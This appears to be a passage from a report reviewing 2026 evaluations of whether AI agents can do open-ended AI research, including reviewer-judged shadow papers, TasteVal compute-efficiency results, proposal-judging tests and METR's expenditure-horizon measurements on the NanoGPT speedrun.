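The researchers disagreed most about whether better judgement could get more out of the same compute. One thought competent people already choose experiments about as well as anyone could. Another thought better-designed experiments alone would make the experimental part of a project 2 to 5 times faster.

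### Engineering finished, research rejected

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an agent could take over a whole project. In what the researchers call a shadow evaluation, they gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 the central question from each of two unpublished machine-learning papers. The original authors then reviewed the agent's work as they would a conference submission. Because nobody had published the answers, the agent couldn't have memorised them or looked them up.

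One question was whether people can measure and control a language model's personality traits by changing its parameters. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables is losing accuracy on new data. The agents had six days, $3,000 of model use and access to GPUs.

The agents did all the engineering without help. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken GPU machines and ran hundreds of experiments. People stepped in only to fix a bug in the software that ran them, to extend the deadline by a day and to ask for a more readable draft. Before the experiment, nine of eleven collaborators had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix.

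The reviewers rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. They found the experiments poorly motivated and the writing hard to follow, though each paper contained a minor but interesting finding. They also thought the agents' first ideas were reasonable and similar to their own early approaches.

The agents' problems began after those first ideas. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tested six approaches on small or artificial datasets, rejected them all within 14 hours, and spent most of the remaining time on a paper arguing that nothing would work. Both agents had other AI models review their drafts, and the reviews raised many of the same objections as the human experts. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of starting again. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

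The result is a reason to doubt that agents can speed up a whole project as much as they speed up the coding. A researcher who gave either question to agents for six days would have got back working experiments but would still have had nearly all of the research to do.

Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the submissions. They had also spent months on their own answers, which might have made them harder to please. The team acknowledges that some members had previously argued that runaway self-improvement by AI was unlikely to come soon. They tried to guard against bias by publishing the reviews and logs. They also repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, which made many of the same mistakes but ran out of money in just over two days. The team couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model, Claude Fable 5, because the company had restricted its abilities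 in AI research.

The larger set of AI-written papers from Zhang and colleagues supports the same conclusion. None of the 117 papers reached the standard of a top conference, but an AI reviewer that saw only the manuscripts rated Claude Code's papers about as highly as the average human submission to a major conference. A finished and plausible paper is therefore weak evidence that an agent has done the research.

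Newer models still fall short on ordinary research work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) judged models on tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as planning research projects and designing graphics, by the standard they apply to people. The two leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. As with PaperBench, that score doesn't mean the models would save 65% of the hours. In November 2026, Hong reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models, including the two that top Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities, met the standard for an employee.

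### Choosing the next experiment

Agents do much better when someone else has chosen the problem and a score shows how well each attempt worked. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested research judgment separately from coding. The model under test described experiments and interpreted the results, while a second agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, wrote the code.

The researchers used eight new tasks, such as choosing training data or making a model resist hostile prompts, and recruited 24 human experts to attempt them. At least two experts tried each task. The experts worked with the same coding agent under the same limits, 40 hours of computing on one H100 GPU and 120 hours of elapsed time. They weren't allowed to use AI to design experiments or interpret results.

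The main measure compares how much computing a model and the best expert attempt needed to reach the same score. If the expert attempt took 40 GPU-hours to reach its final score and the model reached that score in 20, the model's result is 2x. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3x, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15x to 4.37x, and cost about a thirtieth as much per run as an expert.

This affects the R&D speedup through compute, the input that faster coding doesn't increase. If a company's experiments became 2.3 times as informative per GPU-hour, Greenblatt's formula would give an R&D speedup of 1.45x even with no change in labour. But that is a big assumption. Jaffe and Sherburn deliberately chose tasks with quick feedback and easily checked results. Their measure also covers experiments run one after another on a single GPU, whereas a company runs many at once. And a company's own researchers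 may know its models far better than an outside expert who has read up on a task for 4 to 16 hours.

The best models' efficiency on this test has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that, so newer models reach an expert's result much sooner. But their final scores relative to the experts', ignoring the compute used, have doubled every 14.6 months throughout, with no acceleration.

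Opus 5.5 did far worse when Pakhomov and colleagues gave it several GPUs, so a model can be good at designing the next experiment but bad at managing many at once.

Anthropic has tested similar decisions in its own researchers' work. It found 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude Code took a wrong turn, showed models the session up to that point and asked them for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which knew how the session ended, judged the suggestions and preferred Mythos Preview's to the researcher's choice 64% of the time. But at 127 other moments, when the researcher's choice was already strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. A model like this could help catch mistakes, but researchers who always followed it would often do worse.

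Choosing which problem to work on seems harder for models. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models to pick the better of two AI safety research proposals, for 92 pairs. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for human researchers and 50% for guessing. Human researchers disagree on nearly a quarter of the pairs, so the test, unlike TasteVal, has no firm right answers.

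### What agents achieve for the same money

An agent can start ahead of an expert and fall behind later, as o1 did on PaperBench. METR's "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which an agent and a person make equal progress on the same problem. Below that budget the agent makes more progress for the money, and above it the person does. Spending includes the agent's use of language models and the cost of running experiments, so the measure also counts money spent on ideas that don't work.

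METR estimated how much human work it takes to improve the NanoGPT speedrun record. Two leading contributors said that six of their records had taken them about 24 hours each. With other evidence, this suggested that each 1% cut in training time took roughly 16 hours of work, or about $2,500 at $150 an hour. The contributors had spent most of their hours on ideas that failed. One described about 20 hours of tinkering before finding anything that worked, while turning a good idea into a record could take as little as ten minutes. An agent that only shortened that last step would therefore have saved them little time.

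METR then gave six models up to $10,000 and five days each, starting from a record set in March 2026. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but their gains vanished when METR retested them. The best two results were:

| Model | Real cut in training time | Expenditure horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | About 1.5% | $3,300 |
| GPT-5.5 | About 1% | $2,300 |

Each gain is worth one or two typical human contributions. The contest's maintainer would have accepted changes that account for only 50% to 60% of that gain, and would have rejected others as too closely fitted to the exact target. METR estimates that a person could have produced a 1.5% cut for about $3,750, so an agent still searching after spending $10,000 costs more than a person would.

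The horizon is very sensitive to the cost of human work. If a 1% cut takes $1,000 of human work instead of $2,500, Opus 4.8's horizon falls from $3,300 to $120. At $10,000, it rises to $14,400. METR thinks its $2,500 estimate may be too low because it leaves out time spent on background reading and discussing ideas with other contributors.

The runs may also understate what agents can do. METR gave the agents constant access to 32 GPUs, while the human contributors mostly worked on a single GPU. Experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost in most runs, though METR doubts that cheaper experiments would have changed the final gains much. METR also compared agents working alone with people working alone. A person who chose the ideas and left the tuning to an agent might do better than either, but METR hasn't measured that combination.
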